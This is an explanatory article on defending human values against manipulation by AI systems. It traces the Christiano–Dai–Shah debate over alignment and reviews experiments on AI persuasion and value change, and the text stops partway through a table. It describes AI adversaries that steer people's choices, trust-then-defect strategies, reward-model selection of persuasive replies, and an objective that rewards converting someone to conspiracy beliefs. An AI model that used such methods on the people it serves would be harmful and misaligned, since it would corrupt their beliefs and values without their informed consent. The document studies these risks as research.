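# Defending human values against manipulation by other AI systems

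## What the problem is and how it was separated from alignment

Defending human values against manipulation by other AI systems is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The problem arises when many people and organisations run capable AIs, and some of those AIs can change what other people care about. Much of the field's work aims to build an AI that sincerely tries to help its user, but such an AI might still be unable to protect that user from manipulation by other AIs.

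Suppose that Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant, and Alice would gain if Bob held different values. Perhaps she leads a movement and wants his devotion or money. She tells her AI to win him over. It studies how Bob reacts, talks to him under several names, and keeps using whatever works. Bob's AI may fail to notice the campaign, or it may notice but be unable to distinguish it from the ordinary arguments by which people change each other's minds. Both assistants are trying to do what their users want, and Alice's AI contributes to the problem by obeying her. Bob would be in much the same position if the AI trying to change his values were unaligned, meaning that it was not trying to do what any human user wants. The "other AIs" in this problem include both kinds.

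### Intent alignment

"Aligned" has a narrow meaning in this discussion. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Paul Christiano (2018) called an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for the same property. His model was a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Teaching that assistant more about the world or about H would make the assistant better but not more aligned, because the definition covers only motives, not knowledge or ability.

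Christiano gives the example of an AI that goes to the store to buy apples because it believes its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. He counted this AI as aligned. Philosophers would say it is trying to do what the user wants *de dicto* (under that description) but not *de re*, because the particular thing it is trying to do, buying apples, is not what the user wants.

The mistake is a failure of competence because information alone would fix it. If the AI were told about the oranges, it would buy them, with no change to its aims. If another AI knew about the oranges and still bought apples because it was pursuing a commission from the shop, that would be a failure of motivation, even though the purchase was the same. More knowledge would only help that AI earn its commission.

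Christiano also allowed for much more serious errors. An aligned assistant might overlook a terrible side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He explicitly included moral and psychological errors. When Bob's AI mistakes Alice's campaign for honest persuasion, it has misjudged an argument or misjudged Bob, but it is still trying to help him. By Christiano's definition, it remains aligned even as Bob's values change.

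Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. It is unclear what it means for a machine learning system to "try" to do something, because one cannot infer its motives directly from the objective that shaped it, just as one cannot conclude that people aim at reproductive fitness because evolution selected for it. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic. In the discussion that followed, he explained that he meant an idealised want that allows for H being mistaken, not whatever H would say if asked.

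The idealisation matters here because, once Alice has succeeded, Bob will sincerely say that he wants to serve her movement. An AI that took his present wishes as final would help him do so. An AI aligned in the idealised sense would instead try to serve what Bob would want on reflection, but it would have to work out what that was after Alice had deliberately changed him.

### Accidental and deliberate corruption

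In December 2018 Wei Dai, a researcher who had argued with Christiano about these questions for some time, described two problems that he thought the field was neglecting: a user's own aligned AI might corrupt the user's values by accident, and AIs might corrupt people's values on purpose.

Dai reached the accidental problem through an analogy with machine learning. A trained model often behaves well on inputs like those it learned from and badly on others, a problem called distributional shift. Adversarial examples are inputs that look ordinary but produce badly wrong outputs. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. An aligned AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development could not keep up, and their values would then produce more or less random answers about how to use it. It might also search for whatever its user likes most and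 find things that trigger a faulty response, as a more powerful successor to today's video games might. Or a user might ask for help with a moral question and receive an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

Nobody in these cases intends the harm. Dai acknowledged that some of them do not require AI, since people invent new addictions without it. He worried that AI would by default speed up such inventions more than it sped up the understanding of how to handle them safely.

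Deliberate corruption arises in a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some aligned to other owners. Dai argued that people there have a strong incentive to use their AIs to shift other people's values for their own benefit, even when the people manipulated lose more than the manipulators gain. The phrase "defending values against manipulation" refers to this problem, which the Alice and Bob example illustrates.

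The two problems overlap. Bob's AI might stumble on the same wrong but persuasive argument that Alice's AI might look for, and any weakness in Bob's judgement makes both problems worse. Bob's AI has to restrain itself to avoid corrupting him by accident, and it can at least choose to go slowly. But to protect him from Alice, it has to deal with her AI, which it does not control and which may adapt to whatever it does.

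One commenter on Dai's post wondered whether deliberate corruption was a separate problem or one instance of a larger one, in which competing superintelligent AIs could do bad things even if they were all aligned, for example by getting into an arms race. Dai agreed that the larger problem existed and that AIs which were very good at cooperating might deal with it. He singled out manipulation because he expected the terms of any cooperation to reflect how strong each side was beforehand, and he thought manipulation favoured people with simple values over people with complicated and uncertain ones.

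### The exchange of 2018

Dai had raised both problems a few weeks earlier, in the comments under Christiano's post. Christiano first published the post on 7 April 2018, but the exchange began after it was republished on the forum LessWrong. The republication is dated 15 November in the archive of GreaterWrong (2018), an alternative site for reading LessWrong.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a regular newsletter on alignment research, used Christiano's definition to divide all of AI safety into two parts: building an AI that is trying to do what we want, and making it competent enough to succeed. He called this the motivation-competence decomposition. He contrasted it with an older division, which first defines the desired behaviour and then finds a way to produce it by optimisation. A slight mistake in that definition could lead to very bad outcomes, because a powerful optimiser would exploit it.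 Shah expected that a well-motivated AI would also make mistakes, but they seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction. He could also easily imagine one human trying to help another, but he could not imagine a human working out the optimal behaviour for someone else's goals. In his view, the new division therefore put the major and urgent difficulty into one part, motivation.

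Shah also listed drawbacks, chiefly that the division was informal and that little work had yet used it. Dai accepted most of Shah's points for and against the division and added another drawback. It moved problems that Dai considered crucial and urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which suggested that they mattered less. His two examples were helping people to understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Dai did not object to splitting a large problem into smaller ones, but he disputed that the division between motivation and competence separated urgent from non-urgent work.

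Shah treated Dai's two examples differently. He thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values, and that it should avoid drastic and irreversible actions until they did. In effect, that problem could wait for the AI's help. He was less optimistic about manipulation, because defending someone's values probably requires an AI to be very competent, and the AI cannot take its time to become so. He still considered manipulation less urgent because it was further away, but he withdrew that reason later in the exchange. He also said he would be happy to keep the division without the implication about urgency, though he suspected it was too late to separate the two.

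Towards the end, Shah suggested that he and Dai had partly been discussing different questions. He had been thinking about how to get AIs to do what we want, while Dai had been thinking about how to make the future go well. Shah had never meant to include many of Dai's problems in his ranking. He thought they still disagreed about how important those problems were, but less than it had seemed.

### The dispute over the word "alignment"

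Part of the argument was about vocabulary. Dai cited a long article on AI alignment from the reference site Arbital. He thought it was written by someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had helped to establish the term. The article used "AI alignment" for the whole subject of developing advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world, which plainly includes defending Bob. Dai feared that readers of the claim "alignment is the most urgent problem" would not know which sense was meant, and that if he adopted Christiano's sense, he would seem to endorse Christiano's priorities.

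Christiano replied that the Arbital definition was too broad to be useful. Taken literally, it would cover making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions lead to better outcomes, and he rejected any definition that could not separate alignment from capability. He also thought that MIRI's own early usage, which called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, was close to his. Dai proposed that the term cover problems that AI makes much worse and problems that some element of AI design might best solve.

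Christiano partly conceded the point about priorities. In the post he had said that he disliked broader definitions in part because they included subproblems he considered "much less urgent". He now wrote that it was bad to use a definition to implicitly raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have put it that way. He added that it was not obvious to him that alignment deserved higher priority than the problems Dai had named. He still believed, based on some rough numerical estimates, that motivation was the most urgent part. Later in the thread he decided that the post's wording was about right after all, because the narrow definition described one high-priority problem without implying that it covered all of them.

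The two of them nearly agreed to call the broad subject "beneficial AI" and the narrow one "alignment". The concession about priorities matters more than the choice of words. If alignment means intent alignment, then defending Bob against Alice is by definition mostly a separate problem, but that has no bearing on whether anyone should work on it.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on what manipulation is. It usually means an influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, but that description covers many kinds of influence. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three rough families and finds difficulties with each.

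Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance by working in ways its target does not notice. This fits the popular image of subliminal advertising, but nagging and guilt trips are hard not to notice and still seem manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as dressing well for a job interview. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does with Othello. They disagree about whether the manipulator has to regard the result as faulty. This matters for Alice, who may sincerely believe in her movement, because her sincerity would clear her of manipulation only if the manipulator does have to regard it as faulty. A third group counts pressure short of coercion as manipulation, although most of its members claim only that some manipulation takes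 this form.

A test based on results is more convenient for the problem of defence. Manipulation here means influence that changes a person's beliefs or values in a way they would reject on informed reflection. Value corruption is any change in a person's values, intended or not, that they would not endorse on reflection, so it also covers the accidents Dai described. A teenager who nags a parent into buying a phone has manipulated the parent in the everyday sense, but probably hasn't changed the parent's values.

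This way of drawing the line is hard to apply because someone has to know what the person would conclude on reflection, and a skilled manipulator may influence that reflection. Bob's AI can't avoid the difficulty by resolving never to influence him, because it has to choose how to present anything it tells him, and that choice may affect his decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its fatality rate, when some evidence suggests that patients choose differently depending on which they hear.

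The word "values" also has no settled meaning. In ordinary speech it often means what a person currently believes they care about, which Dai called interim values. Corruption only makes sense if interim values can be right or wrong about something further, and what that is depends on one's view of ethics. A moral realist, who holds that there are facts about what is good, would say that a corrupted person has moved away from the truth or lost the means of finding it. An anti-realist, who denies that there are such facts, would say that the person's values have changed against their own idealised preferences about how those values should develop.

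Dai objected when Christiano put the problem in the second way, as one about society's preferences over how its values evolve. Dai said that mathematicians would not describe themselves as having preferences about how their mathematical beliefs evolve, and that they want those beliefs to be true. He thought the anti-realist wording made the problem sound easier, because it left fewer ways for a user to be wrong, and less serious, because whatever values people ended up with would still be theirs. Christiano did not see the difference. He argued that people can be mistaken about their own preferences, which may depend on facts they do not know, and that someone could prefer that their future values "converge on the truth". He asked for an AI design that would be adequate on one view but not the other. Dai offered the case of a user who wants help with a poor method of finding their true values.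 On the realist view the AI could warn that the method would not find them, while on the anti-realist view it could only check that the user really wanted to follow it. Christiano replied that he had never meant "want" so narrowly.

He had a different complaint about the word "corruption". He thought it implied a sharper distinction than anyone could draw, and that people tended to take it as a demand that values stay as they are. Dai thought this was a fair point, and noted that "drift", the usual alternative, had the same problem.

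## How an AI could change what a person values

Alice's AI could change Bob's values by trial and error, without any theory of what values are or how people come to hold them. It would start with a target, such as Bob giving a tenth of his income to Alice's movement. It would then build any kind of model that predicts Bob's responses, perhaps from his past messages or records of how similar people behaved. Using the model, it would pick the message most likely to move him towards the target, send it, watch what he did, correct the model and choose again. It could also change Bob's options, for instance by arranging which invitations reach him or making it harder for him to leave a group he has joined.

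In machine learning, this loop is an optimisation problem, a search for the actions that score highest on some objective. In his December 2018 post, Dai argued that manipulation is a straightforward problem of this kind because the manipulator can easily test for success. Alice's AI only has to check whether Bob now professes the values she wanted or has started doing things that benefit her. A learning system can improve at anything it can attempt many times and score, so Dai expected AIs to learn to manipulate fairly easily. An AI defending Bob has no such score to learn from, since it is unclear how to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion.

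Researchers already measure how AI manipulation changes people's beliefs and behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tracks the two separately. Participants rate their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who cross the midpoint to the side the AI argued for count as a "flip", and those who already leaned that way count if their belief grows stronger. Researchers can compute either number without settling what a participant truly values.

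These scores are simple, which also makes them ambiguous. A donation is some evidence that Bob's values have changed, but he could also have donated out of guilt or to end the conversation. Alice may not care why he gave, but the reason matters a great deal to Bob, because he may regret the donation the next day if he gave under pressure, and probably won't if his values have changed. Most experiments on the subject have the same ambiguity.

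### Whether human values have adversarial examples

The loop can corrupt Bob's values only if some messages would do so and the AI can find them. Dai expected both to be true, by analogy with adversarial examples. An attacker who searches for weaknesses in a program that labels photographs can make it mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for the human eye to notice. Dai thought people's moral instincts were unreliable in a similar way because they had formed in a narrow range of situations.

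He had assumed that people have something like software bugs, which make them behave badly in rare cases. The analogy led him to think that people probably judge sensibly only in a small range of situations, and badly in many of the situations around it. This is much worse for Bob, because a manipulator that might never find a rare bug would only have to push him into an unfamiliar situation, and there are many ways to do that.

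In one of Dai's examples, a person playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Dai asked whether anyone should trust their gut about whether to switch it off. Leaving it running could also be a serious mistake if the computing resources would do more good elsewhere. He also suggested that many ineffective charities might in effect be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that judges how much good one's actions do.

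Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed. He agreed that people's quick, intuitive value judgements would go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments. But he thought people should be able to notice when they are facing something like an adversarial example, because they can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know. He later added that explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions far from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data.

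Dai accepted that people have a safety mechanism of this kind. Intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. He thought this might often be enough to stop other humans from exploiting the weaknesses. However, both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards the conclusion they already want, and sometimes a person is so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai doubted that the mechanism would work against a much stronger optimiser, and he suggested that Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories might be cases where human manipulators had already overcome it. On balance, Shah agreed that there are probably extremely persuasive but wrong arguments, though he found the case less clear for people than for machines.

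Shah also mentioned that adversarial examples made for one neural network tend to fool networks with a different design, so combining several networks gives little protection. This bears on Dai's worry, but whether a person's intuition and reasoning differ enough from each other to do better is an empirical question. People also disagree about which of the two should check the other. One commenter on another of Dai's posts considered reflection dangerous and gut instinct the safeguard, because instinct makes people recoil when a grand theory of society calls for killing a class of people.

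Christiano did not dispute that people behave badly on some inputs, and he thought deliberating well was much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he questioned what the analogy between people and machine learning systems added, because the remedies for the two are quite different. He seems right that it offers little help with remedies. Its main use is to suggest how much to distrust human judgement in strange situations, so it matters how closely people resemble these systems.

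Researchers can measure the resemblance in vision, for example. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that images altered to mislead neural networks also sway the people who look at them, but affect machines far more. This gives some support to both Dai and Shah. The comparison is not quite fair to Dai, though, because the researchers used machine learning models to make the alterations. An attack designed around a model of human behaviour might influence people more.

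### Steering people through a model of their choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such an attack and tested it on volunteers playing simple computer games. The adversary was an AI that controlled some feature of the game and learned to use it to steer the player.

Such an adversary needs far more practice than people can provide, because they play too slowly. Dezfouli and his co-authors therefore began with records of people playing each game without interference. They used these records to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict each player's next choice. The training penalised the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the player's actual choice, so confident wrong predictions received the largest penalties. They then froze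 this "learner model" and trained the adversary on it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the adversary when the simulated player did what the experimenters wanted. They tested the adversary on real people only after this training.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if the choice had earned a reward. The adversary had to make them prefer one square, the target, but it also had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so it could not simply assign more rewards to the target. The 157 players who faced the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

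The adversary managed this through timing, without ever misreporting the result of a choice. In simulations, it first rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so most went unseen. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

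In an attention game with 350 trials, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about each player's performance. Players made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the remaining game, which involved trust, a human investor received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to the AI. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the AI decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously in the early rounds to win the investor's confidence, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them. The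 same method can serve either aim, so its effect on the player depends on the target someone gives it.

The adversary's success depended heavily on its model of the player. In simulations of the two-square game, an adversary trained on the model of human players got that model to choose its target 76% of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm succeeded only 58% of the time on the same human model. Alice's AI would presumably also be less effective if it had a poor model of Bob.

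Alice's AI would also face a difficulty that mirrors Dai's worry about human values. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the learner model was trained only on people's ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor if the adversary pushes people into unfamiliar situations. The strange situations in which Bob's judgement is least reliable may therefore also be those in which Alice's AI is worst at predicting him. This gives him some protection, but perhaps not for long, since the adversary can gather data on how people behave in the new situations and retrain. The researchers proposed this procedure for designing experiments and conjectured that it would often converge.

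These experiments show that the parts of the loop work together on real people. They do not show that anyone's values changed, because the participants did not come to care about the square on the left. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli described the research as "theoretical", although he thought its implications could be staggering.

### Trials of persuasion in conversation

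The adversaries of 2020 had only a few possible moves, whereas a language model can make almost any argument and answer whatever the other person says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across conditions, moved opinion by 9.4 points.

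One part of the project closely resembled the manipulation loop. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a program that scores possible outputs, to predict how much each reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, the persuading AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This method raised the persuasiveness of open-source models by 2.3 points. One small model went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial system. The result fits fairly well with Dai's expectation that the skill would be easy to train, since the team needed only a large set of before-and-after ratings.

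Other attempts to make the AI more persuasive had little effect. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain. For commercial models, choosing replies with the reward model added only about 0.6 points on average, and in one of the two experiments it added nothing. Giving the AI information about the individual, such as their existing attitude and their reasons for it, added about 0.4 points. This small gain is some evidence against the idea that an AI would persuade Bob by studying him and finding his particular weaknesses. However, the conversations were short, and the AI had much less personal information than an assistant might learn over a year.

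Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to reframe the issue to fit the listener's moral outlook, or to use a sympathetic questioning technique called deep canvassing, worked less well than that simple instruction. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, but the inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product. When told to use fabricated information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

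A person can change their mind about a housing policy because they have heard ten new facts about housing, while still caring about the same things. If people in the trials changed their minds mainly in this way, the trials mostly measured changes in belief about what a policy would do, and it is less clear that giving someone a lot of information would change what they ultimately want.

The next large set of trials compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Early AI systems had been no more persuasive than human communicators on average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, registering their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants talked by text with either an AI or a human persuader and were not told which. The comparison group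 chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. In the three experiments on attitudes, the conversations concerned ten British policy questions and lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the ordinary crowd workers. The tournament winners came through four elimination rounds that began with 1,154 people. The debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and they helped choose the issues. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

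| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

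The AI's advantage seems to have come largely from speed and volume. It normally answered within a second, in messages of almost 300 words. When the researchers limited it to a human debater's length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims, a narrow test of Shah's hope that people can notice when something is wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with how much the listener thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

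In the final experiment, an AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm to win donations to Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the comparison group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This shows that the AI's persuasion affected real behaviour, though the sums were tiny and few people would object to the cause.

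### How long the effects last

A change in Bob's opinion that fades within a week is of little use to Alice unless she needs him only once. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the comparison with human experts by asking 2,782 participants to rate the same political issues again, five to ten months after the original conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave. The team had not preregistered this follow-up.

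The decline may be reassuring, since most of the change did not last, but some of it remained ten months after a single conversation of about 15 minutes. This persistence counts against one sceptical explanation of the original results, that participants were telling researchers what they seemed to want to hear. People trying to please an experimenter would have little reason to keep it up for that long.

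The results of these trials may also not carry over to ordinary life. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to have a conversation, and outside a study most people can stop reading. Both Hackenburg papers raise this doubt. The 2026 paper adds that a message's influence on a whole population can depend more on how many people it reaches than on how persuasive it is. It also notes that the human persuaders were strangers, so the AI's advantage may not hold against friends or doctors whom the listener already trusts.

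These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot could quickly swing an election. They apply less well to Bob, who faces one persistent campaign aimed at him. If he already talks every day to an AI that serves Alice, she doesn't have to win his attention, and he may already trust the AI.

### From opinions to values

Experiments in which the AI has a hidden agenda come closer to Bob's situation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) gave participants financial or emotional decisions to make, distinguished beneficial persuasion from potentially harmful manipulation, and concluded that people are susceptible to manipulation. It also argued for testing real people instead of AIs simulating users, because a simulated user lacks the changing beliefs, emotions and sense of consequences that affect how easily a person is manipulated.

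In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot the hidden aim of changing people's moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

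Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 participants had given any rating low enough to be included. Ratings of the other acts did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them.

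The effect lasted strikingly long compared with those in the political trials, but the sample was small. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time, although the researchers report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Whether someone likes a chatbot is only indirect evidence of whether they suspect its motives. The effect was also narrow. Participants' views on how severely to punish the same acts changed little and inconsistently, which one would not expect if their whole moral outlook had moved. The study shows that a chatbot can shift moral judgements about particular cases for at least two weeks, so "moral values" in the title seems too strong.

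*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly and found a much shorter-lived effect. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and completed a standard 57-item questionnaire on basic values, which shows which general aims, such as achievement, tradition and concern for others, a person puts first. Some participants talked through a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before giving their advice. The others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The researchers had told the models to help participants think, without recommending a decision or advocating any values.

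After talking with a model, participants gave more weight to personal aims, relative to social ones, than participants who had only read the text. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, and in the same direction for all three models. By the next task, which involved no AI, it had almost disappeared. The conversations seem to have changed which values people had in mind while making a judgement, but not their underlying priorities.

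Nobody in that study was trying to change the participants' values, so it provides little evidence about what a deliberate attempt could do. Rahman and colleagues also describe older research, without AI, in which experimenters deliberately tried to change people's values by asking them to think through the reasons for a particular value or by making them dissatisfied with their present priorities. A review of 25 such experiments found small to medium effects. The effects of one 30-minute session were still detectable four weeks later. An AI could presumably deliver a session like that to many people and run the loop to improve it.

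None of these trials shows an AI producing a lasting change in someone's basic values. They measured opinions about policies, ratings of particular acts, small donations, and priorities that returned to normal within one task. Most also tested a single short conversation, whereas Alice's AI could work on Bob for years and keep using whatever worked. So it is hard to say how far the results support Dai's fear. They support his claim that AI can learn persuasion from easily measured outcomes. They offer much less evidence for his claim that human values break down outside a small range of familiar situations, because nobody has tried to push participants far outside that range. Doing so would risk lasting harm to them.

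A safer experiment would test whether repeated conversations sustain the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured or make them compound, which they list as an open question. If the effects fade unless renewed, Bob could recover by getting away from Alice's AI for a few months, but if they compound, he might no longer want to leave by the time he had reason to.

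## Why good intentions are not enough to defend someone

If Alice's campaign could leave Bob unwilling to escape it, his own AI would have to protect him before that happened. Its motives are good, but it also has to notice that someone is trying to influence him, judge whether the attempt is manipulation or a good argument, predict what he would endorse on reflection, and intervene without manipulating him in turn. Each step takes a different ability, and wanting to help Bob does not give the AI any of them.

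### What the defender has to do

To notice a campaign, Bob's AI needs to see most of what reaches him and connect messages that arrive from different people at different times. Even if it read everything, it could miss the campaign, because each message may be fine on its own. The adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues caused errors only by reordering shapes, and Alice's AI could similarly send Bob accurate news in a carefully chosen order. It could also win over his friends and have them persuade him. Dai pointed out that nobody would know whether the people they talked to had become mouthpieces for someone else's AI.

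A friend who recommends a book to Bob is trying to influence him without manipulating him. To tell influence from manipulation, Bob's AI has to know enough about the subject to check the sender's claims and see what the sender left out. Even a well-informed AI may find this hard. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other technique did, so an effective campaign may look much like a well-researched argument. Bob's AI can't rely on the sender's motives either, because Alice may want Bob's money and still be right about her cause, while a sincere friend may pass on a terrible argument.

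Predicting what Bob would endorse requires a model of how he reasons and which commitments he would keep if he thought for longer. In the 2018 exchange, Shah was fairly hopeful about a similar task. He thought an AI that knew how a new technology or choice would affect people could probably work out whether they would consider the effect good, though he accepted that predicting the effect was hard. Bob's AI faces another difficulty because it learned about him from his messages and choices, and the recent ones may reflect Alice's influence. If it relies on older ones instead, it may mistake a genuine change of mind for manipulation and try to keep him as he was.

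Bob's AI can block a message, add a warning to it or argue against it, and each of these influences him. A frightening warning might work very well and still be manipulation. Even asking Bob what he thinks could corrupt him if the AI does it badly. Dai compared a person to a badly designed AI, full of security holes, that has passed its tests only on a very narrow range of inputs. He argued that a much more powerful AI could not safely ask such a person just any question. It would have to find smaller questions the person could handle and infer from the answers what they would say about larger ones.

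The defence fails if any of these four steps fails. If each succeeded nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about two times out of three.

### Why attack is easier to learn than defence

Dai argues that attackers have the advantage because Alice's AI gets feedback that Bob's AI lacks. To give Bob's AI similar feedback, someone would need to label many messages as manipulative or honest, and it is unclear who could do it. Before the campaign, Bob has not heard the arguments, so he cannot say which of them deserve to change his mind. Afterwards, he may sincerely say that he is grateful to Alice, even if her AI manipulated him. Outside judges could label the messages, but they would probably disagree about the difficult cases, just as philosophers disagree about the definition of manipulation.

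The defender could learn from a substitute signal, such as whether people later regret what they did. It would then learn to catch high-pressure appeals whose effects wear off. But it would miss the most successful campaigns, because people whose values have changed usually don't regret the change. Regret also takes days or months to appear, while Alice's AI can learn from Bob's next reply. Another substitute is factual accuracy, which would help against lies but not against a misleading selection of truths.

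Bob's AI does have some advantages, since it probably knows him better than Alice's AI does and he trusts it. It could also search for messages that change a simulated Bob's mind and learn to recognise them. But this search would only show which messages are effective. Someone would still have to decide which of those are manipulative, and a defender that blocked every effective message would block the best arguments too. Bob's AI could avoid the decision by cutting him off from everyone, though Dai thought this would badly harm Bob's moral development.

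So Dai seems right about the asymmetry, whether or not simple values give the attacker an advantage. It would remain even if the two AIs were equally intelligent, because only the attacker has a clear measure of success.

### Which changes an AI may cause

Better data might not solve the problem, even if it supplied the missing labels. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what an AI should do if it already knew exactly how its actions would change someone's preferences, and finds no fully satisfactory answer.

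Carroll and colleagues started from a standard model of decision-making called a Markov decision process. At each step the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a reward function scores the step. The AI tries to maximise its total score over a certain number of steps. The reward function never changes in the standard model, so they added a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the world, and the reward function, R_θ, scores the same event differently depending on the person's state at the time.

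In their simplest example, an AI can either expose someone, also called Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. Suppose the AI maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Exposing him at every step puts the total at −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. If the AI plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

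The AI should always do nothing by the original Bob's standards, but always influence him by the converted Bob's standards. No policy is best by both, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. They point out that the same numbers also fit cases where the influence seems desirable. For instance, the numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice and grows to love it. Someone who knew only the numbers could not tell which kind of case it was, so the numbers alone don't justify dismissing the converted Bob's opinion.

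Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give the AI.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Encourages the AI to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what every earlier self wanted |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, including bad ones |
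| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person's values improve beyond that, and can still allow bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
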